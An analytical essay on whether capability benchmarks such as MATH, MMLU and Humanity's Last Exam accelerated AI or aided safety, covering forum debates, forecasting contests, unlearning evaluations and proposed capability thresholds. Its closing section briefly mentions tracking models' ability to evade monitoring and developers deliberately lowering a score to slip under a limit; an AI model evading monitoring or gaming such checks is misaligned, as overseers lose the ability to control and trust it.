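RL Tango is one example of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A model attempts a problem, a program compares the result with the answer key, and training makes the kind of reasoning that succeeded more likely. MATH was well suited to this because its makers had designed it for a program to grade, and those grades can be used as training rewards.

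OpenAI's publications document the use of MATH in GPT-4 and in the step checker. How much MATH contributed to later commercial reasoning models can only be inferred, because developers disclose little about their training data. Any other large collection of problems with an answer key would also have worked.

According to *LeanPRM*, neither PRM800K nor Math-Shepherd covers open-ended proofs, because a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model to judge proofs in ordinary language.

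### Benchmarks as targets

A benchmark can also direct effort by giving researchers a score to improve. Hendrycks and his co-authors clearly intended MATH to do this, since they asked the research community for new algorithms to solve it.

It is harder to show that MATH scores changed what developers did. OpenAI tested its step checker on MATH, but its researchers may have wanted better reasoning anyway and picked MATH because it was the obvious test. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says the added problems were meant to improve mathematical reasoning, and doesn't mention raising MATH scores as a goal.

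DeepMind evaluated Chinchilla on MMLU, which is good evidence that model developers found the benchmark informative. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark sped up capabilities, because DeepMind had already worked out Chinchilla's design from how well models predict text, and the MMLU results confirmed that the design was good.

Developers can also raise a benchmark score without improving the model. Google, for instance, raised Gemini Ultra's MMLU score by switching to 32 attempts per question. Some of the work that MMLU attracted therefore went into presenting results rather than advancing AI.

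Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose most steeply, from roughly 10% in early 2025 to roughly 60% in September 2026. But models improved at almost everything in those 20 months, including tests that were unknown when the exam came out. To credit the exam with part of the rise, one would have to know how much more slowly models would have improved at academic knowledge and reasoning without it. Comparing subjects with and without a famous benchmark would be a start, though researchers tend to build benchmarks where they already expect progress.

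### Money and attention

Scores might also speed up AI by impressing investors, customers and the press. The chief executives of Google and Meta quoted MMLU scores, and Humanity's Last Exam got coverage around the world. None of this shows that a score led an investor to put in money or a company to buy more chips.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 suggests that benchmark scores matter less than products. In an interview posted on LessWrong as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive said that developers had access to the underlying model for about ten months before the launch, and that he had expected one of them to build a chatbot with it. The public took notice when OpenAI made the model easy to talk to, even though it was not much more capable than before.

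In the January 2023 discussion, Hendrycks himself blamed safety researchers for some of the speedup in AI. He said that an OpenAI alignment team's work on InstructGPT, which used human ratings to train models to follow instructions, had brought ChatGPT forward considerably. ChatGPT made Google compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI. If he is right, this is a much bigger acceleration than anyone has attributed to a benchmark. But it came from a method and a product, so it is little evidence of whether MMLU or MATH sped up AI.

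### Would it have happened anyway?

Judging what the benchmarks added means asking how AI research would have gone without them. The closest substitute for MATH was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that also came with training data. OpenAI used training data from both for GPT-4. But GSM8K was much easier, so it stopped being a useful test of new models sooner.

Harder problems were available too. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that many of theirs could be collected from a public website for fans of mathematics contests, where the questions go back decades. The code behind the Khan Academy exercises was also public. A developer who wanted hard problems with known answers could have assembled a similar set with some tedious formatting work. OpenAI itself paid for the 800,000 human marks that were the expensive part of the step-checking project.

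BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022, was a partial substitute for MMLU, whose questions came from free sources. Humanity's Last Exam would have been harder to copy because it needed so many specialists, but by the time it arrived, developers already had many private tests and a growing number of public ones for software and research tasks.

The argument that other benchmarks would have served as substitutes is therefore stronger for 2025 than for 2021. The MATH paper said that few language benchmarks were left to solve, because large models had beaten most of the existing ones. If hard tests were scarce, a good new one would have mattered more. Hendrycks can't easily claim both that MATH filled an important gap and that it made no difference.

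In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture objects to this whole line of defence. It argues that research is not an efficient market, so an idea that looks obvious in hindsight may go unused for years. It adds that if every safety researcher reasons "someone else would have done it", their small contributions to capabilities will add up. This is a fair warning about such reasoning, but it doesn't show that contest problems in particular would have gone unused. That seems unlikely, since GSM8K followed within the year.

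### The exchange on LessWrong

Charlie Steiner, who works on AI alignment, asked on LessWrong why anyone considers capability benchmarks to be safety work. He was thinking mainly of benchmarks that test how well models do machine learning research. He wrote that such a test wasn't much use for his own work and that he couldn't see what a legislator would do with it, but that a company building an AI researcher would learn from it exactly where its model needed to improve.

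Several people answered that governments need measurable thresholds before they can restrict AI, and that benchmark results may change the minds of people who think AI is a fad. Another suggested that the big developers have their own internal tests, so public benchmarks mainly inform people outside those companies. The pseudonymous commenter throwaway 2025 defended the benchmarks most directly, arguing that capabilities "are not bottlenecked on benchmarks" and that adding more is very unlikely to make a significant difference to progress. The same commenter conceded that building capability benchmarks is probably not the most effective work for someone who cares about safety.

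Others in the discussion were less comfortable. One person replied that a benchmark which convinces a sceptic that AI is powerful may also convince them to invest in it. Someone who had worked on WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, was hesitant even about tests of dangerous abilities and didn't want a developer to use WMDP to make a model better at bioweapons. Steiner was less worried about those tests, because a company has a commercial reason to use a bioweapons test to make its product safer. He had doubts instead about tests of research and software engineering, where the company's commercial reason is to make the model more capable.

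A participant also passed on an accusation that Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, made in an interview. Leahy said that AI companies are using the scientists who write evaluations much as cigarette companies used cancer researchers to spread confusion about whether smoking was harmful. This complaint differs from Steiner's because a benchmark could help a company look responsible, or keep regulators waiting for the next result, without affecting AI progress.

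No one in the exchange gave an example of a benchmark delaying a law. One reader objected to the comparison because the evidence against cigarettes was far stronger than the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Another difference is that the tobacco industry wanted research that made its product look less dangerous, while a high score on a capability benchmark tends to make AI look more powerful, which alarms some people and attracts others. Leahy's accusation fits safety evaluations better, since a company can point to them as proof that it has been careful.

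Concern that benchmarks might speed up AI extended beyond forums. Open Philanthropy, which planned to fund new ones, ran a survey on the question in 2023.

### Is the rule itself any good?

Some safety researchers reject the idea that they should avoid capabilities externalities. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, did so in a comment on the Altman interview. Altman had said that work on capabilities and work on alignment are "almost the same thing", and Christiano disagreed with much of that. He argued that if the danger is an AI system that tries to cause harm, what matters is how safe systems are by the time they reach a given level of ability, and reaching that level faster doesn't help.

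But Christiano also thought that avoiding all safety work with some benefit to capabilities would be a bad strategy, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress than one unit of safety progress with none. In his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he added that a community that deliberately avoided making AI systems useful might never learn how to make things work in practice.

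Hendrycks replied that many kinds of safety research don't raise general ability, including most work on resisting attacks, detecting anomalies and looking inside models. He agreed that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters, but he argued for a stricter working rule because researchers judge that balance poorly when money, competition and wishful thinking all push them towards capabilities.

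Christiano guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to externalities, they would speed up overall AI progress by less than 1%. He thought adding the same number of people to capabilities research would speed up progress by perhaps only 3%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and progress depends heavily on computing power.

Christiano's estimate is about side effects, though. He thought safety-minded people had accelerated AI more when they set out to advance capabilities, and his main example was OpenAI's training of GPT-3. MATH falls between the two. It was a far smaller project than GPT-3, but the higher accuracy it encouraged was the stated goal of the work, not a side effect. Christiano's trade of ten units for one also assumes a gain in safety, which the MATH paper doesn't mention.

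### How large could the effect be?

A little mathematics helps to keep the possibilities in proportion. Suppose that capability, on some scale, doubles every *d* years, and that a benchmark causes a one-off improvement by a factor of *k*. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by

*d* × log₂ *k*

years. With a doubling time of one year and an improvement of 5%, that comes to 0.07 years, or about 26 days. The lead stays at 26 days however long the growth continues. An early push has a larger effect only if progress feeds on itself more strongly than in this model, for example because better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

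Nobody knows the formula's *k* for any of these benchmarks. OpenAI could estimate part of it by training the same model with and without the MATH problems, but that would not capture the effect of researchers choosing to work on mathematics because a hard test existed.

METR's early evaluations of GPT-4 may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that let the model pursue goals on its own. A participant in a LessWrong discussion guessed that the evaluations brought such programs forward by no more than a few weeks, since many others were working on the same idea. This is one person's guess about a different kind of test, but the same reasoning applies to MATH.

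In a debate with Conjecture, Christiano suggested that making AI look a year more advanced now might bring truly dangerous systems forward by only half a year, because computing power and investment take time to catch up. He still thought faster progress was probably harmful on balance by 2023.

A reasonable guess is that MATH sped up progress in mathematical reasoning by weeks or a few months. It probably had some effect, since OpenAI chose it for both GPT-4 and the step checker. A speedup of a year or more is hard to believe because the contest problems were already on a public website. MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam supplied less training material, so their effect was probably smaller, unless publicity around their scores brought AI companies money they would not otherwise have raised.

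## What did safety gain from the capability benchmarks?

Safety researchers use the capability benchmarks, chiefly MMLU, to check whether a safety method has made a model less capable. The scores also showed people who expected AI to improve slowly that it was improving faster. Policy gained much less, because the main legal thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, not on benchmark scores.

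### A check on safety methods

A safety method can make a model harmless by destroying its useful abilities, so researchers who test such a method need to measure those abilities as well as the harm they want to reduce.

Li and colleagues compared CUT, their unlearning method, with three older ones on the small model Zephyr-7B. They wanted a low score on WMDP and a high one on MMLU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
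| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B, unchanged | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| After CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| After SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| After SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| After LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% |

Zephyr's biology score fell from 40.5 to 4.3 points above random guessing, so CUT removed about 89% of the measurable knowledge. By the same calculation, it also removed about 4% of what MMLU measures.

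Among the older methods, SSD looks better than SCRUB by more than four points on cybersecurity. But SSD also lowered the MMLU score by 17 points, compared with about five for SCRUB, so much of its apparent success came from damage to the whole model.

MMLU's division into 57 subjects was also useful because it revealed losses that barely change the overall average. CUT left college biology and college computer science mostly intact but greatly lowered the scores in virology and computer security, which include a lot of harmless introductory material. If a model dropped 40 points in two subjects and none in the other 55, its average would fall by only 1.4 points. Li and colleagues concluded that CUT removes too much and urged others to make it more precise by training with harmless texts from the same fields.

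This is a real but modest gain for safety. Researchers could have used another broad test if MMLU hadn't existed, and the method they were checking has not visibly reached a commercial model. But the practice has lasted, and *Distinguishable Deletion*, from May 2026, still pairs WMDP with MMLU in the same way, years after MMLU stopped separating the leading models. A saturated benchmark can still detect damage, especially in the small models that academics can afford to train.

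Capability benchmarks also influenced the design of safety benchmarks. Li and colleagues cite MMLU and GPQA as precedents for WMDP's multiple-choice format. The "safetywashing" study relied on capability benchmarks to determine which safety benchmarks measured something other than capability.

### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021, a few months after MATH came out, Steinhardt's research group started a contest to predict the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. These were the results for the first year:

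| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (recognising pictures altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but it rose by 43. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. On both MATH and MMLU, the result fell outside the range they had considered 90% likely.

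The forecasters had some excuses. Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline, so the miss would have looked quite different if the deadline had been one day earlier. The prizes were also only about $20 per person for each question. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by then.

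Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the forecasters, and their prediction of over 50% on MATH by 2025 surprised him. He thought most machine learning researchers would have guessed even lower than he did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

One lesson is that a very low first score is a poor predictor of how long a benchmark will last. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Forecasters should allow for a large jump in scores when researchers have tried only a few models and methods on a test.

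The contest also allowed a rough comparison between progress in capability and in safety. Of the four measures, only resistance to altered pictures fell short of its forecast, and Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that abilities seemed to be improving quickly and safety properties slowly. A shortfall of four points on one benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but nobody could have made the comparison without a capability benchmark.

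Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. They were fairly close to the best scores that month, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

Other forecasters repeated the mistake on a larger scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some experts in a relevant field and some "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions. The experts gave a probability of 21.4% to the MATH result that later occurred and 25% to the MMLU result. The superforecasters gave 9.3% and 7.2%.

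The same tournament shows that these benchmarks are a limited guide to danger. Its organisers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on existential risk deserved more trust, but they found almost no correlation between that accuracy and those views. The short-term questions also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, so this wasn't a clean test of AI forecasting. Still, the fact that someone predicted MATH scores well in 2022 is little reason to trust their view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

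Later forecasts were better. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecast of 88% was about seven points too high. The biggest miss was on Cybench, the set of hacking problems, which was also the test most closely related to a specific danger. Forecasters expected 62%, and the best score was 82%.

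All of this shows people changing their beliefs, but safety benefits only if they then act differently. A researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes a typical case in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She made predictions about 2026 in mid-January, and by February she thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. A safety researcher who revises a forecast like that may well choose more urgent projects. But the METR researcher's evidence came from METR's tests of long software tasks, not from exams.

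### Thresholds in law

Policymakers read about these benchmarks. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which about 30 countries backed, used GPQA among other tests to show how quickly models were improving. Humanity's Last Exam later expressed hope for a similar use.

Legal duties depend on measures other than capability benchmarks. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model currently counts as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft US federal bill from September 2026 uses the same figure, together with a revenue test of $500 million.

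Lawmakers have good reasons to prefer computing power over benchmark scores for setting thresholds. A company can estimate it before training begins, and it doesn't saturate. An MMLU threshold from 2021 would have needed replacing within a few years, and the questions were already public. But better methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so the models below a fixed threshold gradually become more capable.

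Benchmarks have a minor formal role in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, but a company can claim an exemption by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. That judgement depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. If a company slightly updates a model that outsiders have already examined, similar scores could help it avoid a second examination. The benchmark would then be helping to relax a safety duty, which may be sensible for a small update but is hard to count as a gain for safety.

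Companies' own frameworks rely more on tests of dangerous abilities, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, than on general exams. xAI set the clearest numerical release limit based on one of these researchers' tests, but that test was MASK, a safety benchmark, and xAI has since dropped the limit.

### Did fame buy influence?

Benchmarks might also have helped safety indirectly, by giving their makers reputation, money or access that they then used for safety work. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial.

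Hendrycks is the best example of a safety researcher whose capability benchmarks helped his safety work. MMLU at least gave him something to discuss with Elon Musk, whose company xAI later used WMDP and MASK. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, co-supervised WMDP with Hendrycks, and their organisations later worked together on MASK and Humanity's Last Exam. WMDP drew on 21 institutions, including xAI, SecureBio and several universities. A well-known benchmark maker can probably recruit such a group more easily than an unknown academic can.

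But Hendrycks was also known for, among other things, the Center for AI Safety and its statement on extinction risk. The partnership with Scale AI on WMDP came before Humanity's Last Exam, so the exam can't explain it. MMLU may have contributed, but there is no good way to tell how much.

GPQA is a smaller example. Its first author, David Rein, now works at METR and co-wrote METR's best-known paper, as he explains in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Making a respected benchmark is a natural qualification for a job that involves making more. But Rein was already working on safety when he made GPQA, so the benchmark may have helped his career without bringing the field a new researcher.

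If a funder or company said that a capability benchmark had persuaded it to support safety work, that would be much better evidence than any of these connections.

### What safety researchers thought in 2023

Open Philanthropy asked experienced people in the field whether measuring capabilities would do more good than harm. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, wanted to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, but she thought the benefits would outweigh that harm. She thought the results could convince people that such AI was near, if it was, and allow "a regime of precautions gated to capabilities", in which a developer would have to add safeguards once its model could do certain things.

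Cotra worried about making a harmful decision alone that most informed colleagues would have stopped. In late summer 2023 she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years, and 30 replied. Her main question about the request for proposals (RFP) was "would running this RFP be positive or negative". She asked them to answer "ignoring opportunity cost" and "according to your all-things-considered view".

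| Answer | People |
| --- | --- |
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Twenty-five of the 30 were on the positive side, but when Cotra asked for their first instinct, only 16 liked the idea and 11 said they felt torn.

Four people allowed Cotra to publish their reasons or doubts. Jonathan Uesato was confident that the programme would help, and even more confident about tests of specifically dangerous abilities, which would do less to advance AI in general. Oliver Habryka thought small projects that adapted existing models for under $1 million were probably good, but that a $5 million effort to train leading models in game environments would be bad. Daniel Kokotajlo was positive, but put the chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time at about 50%, although respondents had been told to ignore that consideration.

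Nate Soares had no idea whether the programme would help. He feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed dangerous abilities.

The main problem with the survey is that Cotra chose the 47 people herself. The 17 who didn't reply matter less, because even if all of them had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have been in favour. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy people and known sceptics, but everyone had made a career in AI risk, and many such people have an interest in measurements that might persuade others to take the risk seriously. Her email also gave her own conclusion before asking for theirs. Her husband, Paul Christiano, was among those who replied, and he ran the parent organisation of the team whose tests she held up as a model. That team, now METR, couldn't apply for the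 grants.

The survey doesn't show whether MMLU and MATH were good for safety. Cotra asked about future tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and the answers were expectations from 2023, so they don't show what the tests later achieved. An agent test can show whether a model could run a cyberattack or take over an engineer's job, which is a more natural trigger for a precaution than an exam score. But agent tests may also give developers more information about what to improve. The general argument that information about capability can be worth some acceleration also applies to MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, but not to the training exercises that came with MATH.

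### Measuring without deciding

By 2026, some people who had worked on capability evaluations were less hopeful. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who had written a task for METR, argues that measurements of general ability now mostly serve the companies and investors who want more of it.

The essay's main example is METR's time horizon. METR times human experts on a range of tasks and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. A graph of these figures over time became perhaps the most famous result in AI safety. In January 2026, two partners at Sequoia, a large venture capital firm, cited METR's work and presented the performance of AI agents as the exponential curve to bet on. The essay infers that the graph probably brought AI more investment. It compares the graph to Moore's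 law, a prediction about computer chips that became a target because manufacturers feared falling behind it.

The inference about money is plausible but unproven, since Sequoia had many other reasons to invest in AI. The essay also concedes that governments seem to learn from such evidence. More usefully, it distinguishes tests of general ability from tests of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. A monitoring test is "opinionated on how AI development should continue", because a bad result shows a developer what to fix for safety's sake, which a general ability test doesn't do. The essay extends its criticism to the Center for AI Safety's evaluations, and the point seems even stronger for exams than for METR's graph, since a high score on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't show which precaution to take.

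One reader of the essay defended METR by arguing that it does draw conclusions from its measurements. METR used the time horizon to argue that about six months of development beyond GPT-5.1 would pose little risk of certain kinds if trends held. The reader added that models improve because developers scale them up, whether or not anyone charts their progress.

A better reply is to decide in advance what developers will do when a measurement reaches a given level. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations, so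 lower is better. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common perplexity limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, was sympathetic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected that measuring text prediction ignores what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives his examples. GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on prediction alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

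Kaplan also wants companies to track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Such tracking could give capability benchmarks the safety role they have mostly lacked. Epoch AI, for instance, calculates a single capability index from 59 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the hardest MATH problems. Even saturated benchmarks therefore help place older models on the same scale as new ones.

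As of early December 2026, these are still proposals, and none has been used to stop a model. They would also reverse the incentive that made the exams popular, because a company that now gains publicity from a high score would have a reason to score low if a high score meant waiting. Kaplan similarly complains that a developer could deliberately worsen a model's prediction score without making the model weaker. Someone other than the developer would need to run a benchmark that limits development.
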